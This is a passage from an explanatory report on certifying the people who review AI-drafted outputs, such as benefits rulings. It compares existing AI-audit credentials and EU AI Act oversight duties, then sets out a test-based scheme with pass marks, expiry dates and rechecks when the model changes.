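The standard requires post-editors to be able to translate, have a good command of both languages, do research, understand both cultures, use the technology and know the subject. They must also have a general understanding of machine translation and its common errors. None of the credentials above has requirements so close to an output reviewer's job. Subject knowledge, research and an understanding of machine translation errors correspond to three of the skills a referee needs.

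To show that she has these competences, a post-editor needs a degree in translation or languages, a degree in another subject plus two years' full-time experience, or five years' full-time experience. The translation company must keep evidence of this. The standard does not require her to take a test on text with known errors.

Experience is weak evidence that someone can catch mistakes. A post-editor who has corrected machine translations for five years may have missed the same kind of error throughout, because customers who can't read the source language won't notice a fluent mistranslation. The post-editing standard also recommends keeping as much of the machine's wording as possible. This saves time and prevents needless rewriting, but it might make a post-editor reluctant to change a sentence that reads well but has the wrong meaning. A benefits office could copy the standard's list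 of competences, but it would need its own test to find out who has them.

Post-editors also have an easier job in one respect, because they have the whole source text and can find most errors by comparing it with the translation. A referee may have to work out which law applies before she can compare anything.

### Certificates for AI agents

Some certificates with similar names are for AI systems, not people. The Cloud Security Alliance calls AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs, a "certification standard for AI agents". Fieldguide (2026), an audit software company whose own agents went through the process, says testers run thousands of scenarios based on real incidents to try to make an agent misbehave, and retest it at least every three months.

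In October 2026 AIUC and the American accountants' body, the AICPA, announced a joint offering. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The offering combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security. The certificate goes to the agent, not to the accountant who does the examining.

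Company announcements can blur whether a credential belongs to a person, a firm or an AI system. The AIUC-1 certification that KPMG announced is for one of its own AI systems, so having worked there does not make a job applicant certified. AIUC also accredits firms that carry out AIUC-1 audits. The accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation, and the full accreditation it will receive after completing an audit under observation will also belong to the firm.

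A certified agent may make fewer mistakes, but its certificate provides no information about the person who checks its work. Suppose certification led the example team's supplier to halve the error rate to 1%. The reviewers would receive 40 serious errors a week instead of 80, but the share of their flags that were right would fall from 22% to 12%, and the prevalence effect could lower their catch rate.

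### Whether auditors need to catch errors

One criticism of these credentials is that they test knowledge. The Duolingo proctors did well on routine checks but still accepted many false alerts. If a routine test of the job itself can miss that weakness, an exam on governance probably will too.

The issuers can fairly reply that they certify people for a different job. ISACA argues that someone who audits AI systems needs to understand models, data science, statistics and mathematics, and it assumes that candidates already know how to audit. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* quotes Robert Seamans, a business professor at New York University, on one possible assignment, an AI system that screens résumés for a large company. Suppose the system accepts 40% of men and 30% of equally qualified women. Each rejection could look reasonable on its own, so someone reading the résumés one by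 one could miss the problem. An auditor would have to compare the two rates and know how many applicants she needed to draw a conclusion. With 100 men and 100 women, the ten-point gap would have a margin of error of 13 points; with 1,000 of each, it would be about 4. She would also have to know whether the law allowed the difference.

Sampling also matters in Nevada, where the drafting tool had to reach a 90% success rate. A tool with a true rate of 85% would get at least 18 of 20 test cases right 40% of the time, but at least 90 of 100 only about 10% of the time. An auditor who asked who chose the agency's test appeals and how many there were would protect claimants better than one who carefully reread a few rulings.

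So the reply is right about much of an auditor's work, but it has two gaps. The first is that an audit's figures often depend on how well somebody catches errors. Suppose the testers catch 70% of the wrong rulings, as the example team did, and a colleague removes their false alarms. A tool that was wrong in 14% of cases would then appear to be wrong in 9.8% and would pass. The auditor could discover this without reading the rulings herself, but she would have to ask whether anyone had measured the testers' catch rate. An exam could easily include that question.

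The second gap concerns auditors' own use of AI. AAIA covers using it to plan, carry out and write up audits. An auditor who asks an AI to summarise 500 contracts becomes a reviewer of its output, and knowing AI governance law will not help her notice if it invents a clause. The IIA's course at least gives auditors practice for this situation.

The White House's September accord with AI companies calls for independent assessments but doesn't define who is qualified to make them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, thinks that assessments need both people who understand how models behave and people who know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter entry rules. But the argument fits the Nevada example, where one person might design the sample and another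 judge the rulings.

### Evidence that holders do better

No published study seems to have tested whether holders of any of these credentials catch more errors in AI outputs than other people. The issuers instead cite pay and testimonials, neither of which shows that holders catch more errors. ISACA tells candidates that independent studies rank its certificates among the best paid in information technology, but AAIA holders need an audit qualification before they start, so they might have earned more anyway. BABL AI publishes praise from former students, several of whom say the course made them more confident.

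Any link between passing an exam and reviewing AI outputs well is probably weak. Even PERFORMS scores, which come from the same task as radiologists' daily work, correlate only weakly with their results in practice, and an exam that never shows the candidate an output resembles reviewing much less.

The example team could run a small study by giving its declared test, with 40 flawed cases, to ten AAIA holders and ten auditors with the same background but no AAIA. If people's true catch rates typically varied by about 10 percentage points, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the study could detect only a large advantage for AAIA holders.

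If the team was using the result to decide whom to hire, it wouldn't matter whether the certificate had made holders better or better people had chosen to take it. But paying for Ana to take the exam would help only if the certificate had made holders better. To find that out, the team would have to test people before and after they studied for the exam, along with a similar group who didn't study for it.

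An employer filling a single vacancy would learn more from a sample of the actual work than from the certificate. An applicant could judge ten flawed and ten sound drafts in a little over three hours. Someone who catches 85% of errors would find at least eight of the ten flawed drafts about 82% of the time, and someone who catches 70% would do so 38% of the time. The test is too imprecise to be the only basis for hiring, and an applicant new to benefits law may do badly only because she hasn't learned the rules yet. The drafts should come from the practice library, because an applicant who doesn't get the job has no reason to keep the answers secret.

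## Setting up a certificate for output reviewers

An employer that wants a certificate showing that reviewers catch errors will probably have to create one, because the main AI-auditing credentials don't test for that. The employer should first check whether any legal requirements limit its choices.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to setting a standard for reviewers. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits and many medical applications. Most code review falls outside the category, as would assessing a claim for spoiled food.

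Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias. The awareness requirement is modest, because most of the spacecraft students who were only warned that their aid could fail still overlooked its first missed alarm. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 also requires a form of double reading. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

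Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them generally do not have to comply unless their design later changes significantly.

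The amendment also weakened Article 4, which already applies to any employer that uses AI. Employers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they only have to take measures to support AI literacy. A comparison by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that the new text adds that employers need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers relaxed the duty because a strict one did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Commission had wanted to drop the employers' duty, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this form.

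None of the three articles names a certificate, so an employer can choose its own evidence. The table suggests what to keep.

| Duty | Useful evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Records of training that matches each person's job and AI system | A policy that nobody has acted on |
| Competence and training (Article 26) | Results on known-answer cases from the same system, with records of practice | An attendance list or a certificate in AI governance |
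| Authority and support (Article 26) | A written right to reject drafts, enough time to read them, and examples of rejected ones | A senior job title |
| Ability to understand the system and resist over-reliance (Article 14) | The supplier's account of known failures, and reviewers' catch rates when the AI is wrong | A slide warning about automation bias |

An employer could have everything in the middle column without issuing a certificate, so the reason to issue one has to be something other than legal compliance.

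### Moves towards a profession

In June 2026 the British government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, the country's professional body for information technology. *AI assurance* means assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy and reporting the result, so the consortium is mainly concerned with people who audit AI systems. Its members include UKAS, which accredits certifying organisations in Britain, and the national standards body, BSI. In its first year the consortium is to produce a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work out what information assessors need from the companies they assess.

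Certificates would come later. BCS's chief executive says the profession should "ultimately" have its own registrations and certifications. An employer that wants the skills framework to cover people who read individual outputs could raise this with the consortium's industry advisory group, which the trade association techUK runs.

In the United States, demand for assessors is growing faster than agreement on who they should be. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls for their most advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. President Trump called the accord morally binding,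 but it creates no legal duties. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December, though there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai points out that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An assessor might even have helped design the controls it is judging. Desai wants minimum qualifications and disclosure of commercial ties. Her firm would gain from such rules, but she is right about what the accord omits.

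American proposals differ on whether evaluators should need official approval. A 2025 California bill would have had the state's attorney general certify the organisations that assess AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill from June 2026, has a part on independent verification. In October, The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that Anthropic had been circulating a bill in Congress that would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

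A licence could keep out assessors who are incompetent or too close to their clients, but it could also leave the work to a few large firms. In *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), one auditor complained that the auditing requirements of the EU's Digital Services Act were so demanding that the market had largely gone to the four biggest accounting firms.

These plans all cover people who assess AI systems or the companies that build them. An employer of output reviewers can borrow ideas from the plans but can't expect a ready-made scheme soon.

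### Designing the scheme

ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for certifying people, is the best guide to building a scheme. It covers how a certifier should define the job, examine candidates, make decisions and deal with complaints, but leaves the questions and the pass mark to the certifier. A team of 20 is too small to become an accredited certifier, but it can follow the same steps.

The standard requires a *job analysis*, a study of what people in a job have to do and what they need in order to do it. For output reviewers, an employer has done most of this work once it has classified the errors that reviewers miss and the skills needed to catch them. The remaining task is to check the result against several workplaces, because one office's habits may not be typical. If referees in one office never open the hearing transcript, an analysis of that office alone might leave transcripts out.

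A certificate should be easier to set up for output reviewers than for AI-system auditors, because approving, correcting or referring a draft ruling is a much narrower task than auditing a system. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that assessors need technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, but disagreed about what assessors should do with it.

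The next decision is the certificate's scope. A general certificate in reviewing AI outputs would be useful to more people, but it would imply broader skill than the evidence supports. Reviewers can't catch errors in subjects they don't know, and practice on one kind of failure didn't help the spacecraft students with another. Groves and colleagues warn that someone with a general certificate might wrongly assume it qualified them for a specialised field. One interviewee wanted something general enough to survive change but "precise enough that it actually has any meaning at all".

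The certificate should therefore cover one subject and one class of system. For the example team, the subject is unemployment benefits, and the class is AI that drafts rulings from a case file that the reviewer can also read. The information the reviewer sees matters more than which company made the AI. An insurance employee who sees only a summary of a claim has a different job, even if the same company's model wrote the summary.

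Groves and colleagues recommend modular certificates, which let people add specialisms over time. A referee who moved to housing benefits could keep credit for the parts of the job that stay the same, such as using the office's referral rules, but would take a new test on housing cases.

The main requirement should be a performance test on known-answer cases, such as the team's declared test with 40 flawed drafts and 40 sound ones. Candidates should work in the usual software with the usual sources. ISO/IEC 17024 allows practical as well as written examinations and doesn't favour multiple choice. A certifier may not require its own course if another gives an equivalent result, and the team could go further by letting anyone take the test, however they learned. The test should allow extra time or different equipment for candidates who need it because of a disability, if the job can allow it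 too.

A panel should then set the pass mark. A common way to do this is the Angoff method, named after the psychologist William Angoff. Each member imagines a reviewer who is only just good enough to approve rulings alone, and estimates the chance that this reviewer would catch the error in each flawed case. Each member then adds up their estimates, and the average of these totals becomes the pass mark. Suppose the panel's estimates for the team's test are as follows.

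| Difficulty | Cases | Chance that a borderline reviewer catches the error | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13 | 90% | 11.7 |
| Medium | 14 | 70% | 9.8 |
| Hard | 13 | 45% | 5.9 |
| Total | 40 | | 27.4 |

Rounding up gives a passing score of 28 out of 40, or 70%, well below the 80% the team had provisionally chosen. At 80%, the borderline reviewer would pass only about 6% of the time, although the panel considers her good enough. At 70%, she would pass about half the time, as expected for a borderline reviewer.

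Experts often misjudge difficulty, so the panel should revise its estimates after seeing how many trial readers caught each error. It should set the limit on false alarms the same way. ISO/IEC 17024 says that no single interest should dominate the design of a scheme, so the panel might include experienced referees, a lawyer who represents claimants and someone from another office. A panel made up only of managers who are short of reviewers would be tempted to set a low standard.

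*Trainers should not examine their own students.* A trainer wants her students to do well, and she might teach to the cases she has seen in the test. Under ISO/IEC 17024, someone who has trained a candidate normally can't examine that candidate for two years, and whoever makes the final decision must have neither trained nor examined the candidate. The example team could exchange examiners with another benefits office. It should also make sure the certifier earns the same fee whether a candidate passes or fails.

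The certificate needs an expiry date because reviewers' skills and AI systems change. Toxicologists on a British register renew every five years, according to Groves and colleagues, but that is too long for a job in which the AI may change several times a year. Two years is a compromise between keeping up with the AI and limiting the cost of testing. Renewal should require passing a new test, since a record of study hours wouldn't show whether someone still catches errors. The quarterly refreshers would continue between tests.

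Testing 20 people takes 267 hours, and experts need about 80 hours to check a new set of 80 cases. Spread over two years, this comes to about 174 hours a year, or 0.5% of the team's reviewing time. The practice course takes eight hours for each extra error caught, so the certificate would have to prevent about 22 missed errors a year to be as good a use of time. If the team would run the test anyway, certifying people takes little extra time.

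An employer also needs rules for withdrawing a certificate. Good grounds would be leaking test cases, approving outputs without opening them, or failing a renewal test and its retests. One serious missed error should not be enough, because a reviewer who catches 85% of errors still misses about 30 a year. The employer should suspend the certificate after a three-month absence, until the reviewer completes the usual refresher.

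Anyone who fails or loses a certificate should be able to appeal to people who had no part in the decision. Some appeals will claim, sometimes correctly, that the answer key is wrong. The candidate should be able to see the disputed case under supervision, and the certifier then retires it from testing. If the key was wrong, the certifier rescores everyone who took that test, including those who didn't complain. During the appeal, the reviewer can keep working if a colleague also reads the outputs she reviews.

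A certificate from this scheme might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permits the holder to | Approve or reject draft rulings on unemployment benefits without a second reader |
| System | AI drafts based on a case file, with the file and the law available |
| Excludes | Medical questions, other benefits, and summaries without the file |
| Result | Caught 33 of 40 errors; wrongly flagged 2 of 40 sound drafts |
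| Working conditions | At least ten minutes per draft on average; no more than 200 drafts a week |
| Authority | Only another certified reviewer or a specialist may reverse the holder's decision before issue |
| Model used in the test | September 2026 |
| Valid | 1 March 2027 to 28 February 2029 |

The working conditions are included because a test that allows ten minutes per draft doesn't show what a reviewer can do in three minutes.

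### When the AI model changes

When the AI changes, the effect on a reviewer's certificate should depend on how much the reviewer's job changes. Cancelling the certificate for every new model would make the team spend much of its time retesting, but ignoring all changes could leave reviewers certified to catch errors that the AI no longer makes.

A change in speed or page layout needs only a note to staff. If the supplier replaces the model but the reviewer's task stays the same, the certificate should remain valid while the team runs a short check. If the new system also changes what the reviewer sees or decides, for example by replacing the case file with a summary, it falls outside the certificate's scope and reviewers need a new test.

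For a replaced model, the team could proceed like this:

1. The supplier gives notice before the change, as its contract should require.
2. The team runs the new model on old claims with settled answers and looks for unfamiliar errors.
3. Experts prepare 20 flawed and 20 sound drafts from the new model.
4. Every reviewer gets a short lesson on the new errors, then judges ten of the flawed drafts and ten of the sound ones.
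5. The team compares its overall catch rate with the one from its last declared test, on cases of similar difficulty.

Ten flawed cases are far too few to judge one person, so only the team's result should count. Twenty reviewers would make 200 judgments on flawed drafts. If their catch rate is more than about six percentage points lower than in the declared test, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The margin is actually somewhat wider because reviewers share cases. After a larger drop, the team would practise on the new errors and everyone would take a full test. Until they passed, second readers would check the riskiest drafts.

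The check takes about 107 hours, of which experts spend 40 preparing cases. With four new models a year, it would take 428 hours, which is more than the full test takes. An office in that position should ask the supplier to change models less often, or share its cases with other offices that use the same tool.

The old claims in step two are a weak safeguard by themselves. At an error rate of 2%, 400 drafts contain only about eight serious errors. That is enough to notice a rise to 5%, but the sample could easily miss a rare new type of error. The drafts with planted errors in live work should therefore include some from the new model as soon as experts can prepare them.

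### Whether a certificate is worth having

Nearly everyone Groves and colleagues interviewed thought some form of certification or accreditation would help AI assurance. Many expected it to help assessors demonstrate their quality to clients. Several thought their own organisation should do the certifying, so commercial interest may explain some of their enthusiasm. The interviewees were talking about assessing AI systems, but part of their argument also applies to output reviewers.

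The strongest reason to certify output reviewers is that it would let employers compare their skill. An employer choosing between two experienced reviewers currently has little evidence of which one is better. If both have taken the same test under the same conditions, the employer can compare how many errors each caught and how many false alarms each raised. Reviewers who change jobs could also take proof of their ability with them.

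A certificate could also give reviewers more authority. A reviewer who doubts a draft may hesitate to reject it if her manager is worried about the backlog. Rejecting it would be easier if the office's rules said that a certified reviewer's decision holds unless another qualified person reverses it. That authority comes from the rule, which the office could adopt without a certificate, but managers may be more willing to accept the rule if the reviewers it protects have passed a demanding test.

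However, a certificate can give false comfort. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of people wrongly believed that AI tools must have a certificate before they reach the market. People may also assume that a certified reviewer catches nearly every error. In the example team, reviewers catch 84% of the errors that they know enough to catch, but only 70% of all errors. A certificate based on the first figure would describe the reviewers accurately but overstate how well the office protects claimants, so the office should publish its overall catch rate alongside the certificate.

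A certificate is more likely to give false comfort when it requires only that some activity took place. One interviewee complained that companies could meet parts of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, with either very little work or an enormous amount: "if I could build a Walmart between the two, then it's not really useful." A reviewer's certificate based on hours of training would have the same fault.

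Certificates also create barriers to entry. The test takes 13 hours and the practice course 72, which is hard to fit around another job unless the employer pays. Requiring a degree or five years' experience would exclude people who could pass the test. Groves and colleagues suggest separate levels for newcomers and experienced assessors. For output reviewers, it may be enough to let newcomers work under a second reader until they pass. Experienced reviewers may see no reason to take the test, but if only beginners are certified, the certificate could become a sign of inexperience. The office should therefore test its best reviewers too.

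The most serious objection is that an employer could use the certificate to shift blame. When a claimant wrongly loses benefits, the office could point out that a certified reviewer approved the ruling, even if that reviewer had only three minutes to read it or nobody on the team could have recognised the error. The AI Act requires the organisation to provide competent and properly supported oversight. Writing the working conditions into the certificate helps by creating a record of who broke them, but it won't help much unless reviewers can refuse an excessive workload without risking their jobs.

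Standards can also lag behind the systems they cover. One interviewee estimated that methods for evaluating AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. The certifier can reduce this lag by keeping the testing method constant and updating the test cases, but it will still need experts to find the new errors. A standard may also use the wrong measure from the start. New York City requires independent audits of hiring software for bias, but several interviewees thought the required measure inadequate, and one noted that it doesn't measure the software's accuracy. Similarly, a standard for reviewers that counted only the errors they caught would reward people who flag everything.

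Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is not a "silver bullet". They base this on a small set of interviews and acknowledge that the interviewees' incentives may conflict. Still, their conclusion fits what is known about other professions, where test scores often predict job performance only weakly.

The example team should therefore begin with an internal authorisation. Reviewers who pass the test may approve rulings alone, and the others work with a second reader. This arrangement would have most of the benefits of a certificate without making public claims that the team can't yet support.

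Before offering anything more, the team would need to know whether reviewers who pass catch more errors in live work than those who fail. It could compare the two groups' results on planted errors from the year before the test, since anyone who fails will get extra practice afterwards. Suppose 15 reviewers pass and 5 fail. If reviewers' true catch rates typically vary by about 10 percentage points, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so a useful test might appear worthless. If ten offices shared the test and 200 reviewers took it, the margin would fall to about 3.5 points, and the expert checking would fall from four hours per reviewer to 24 minutes.
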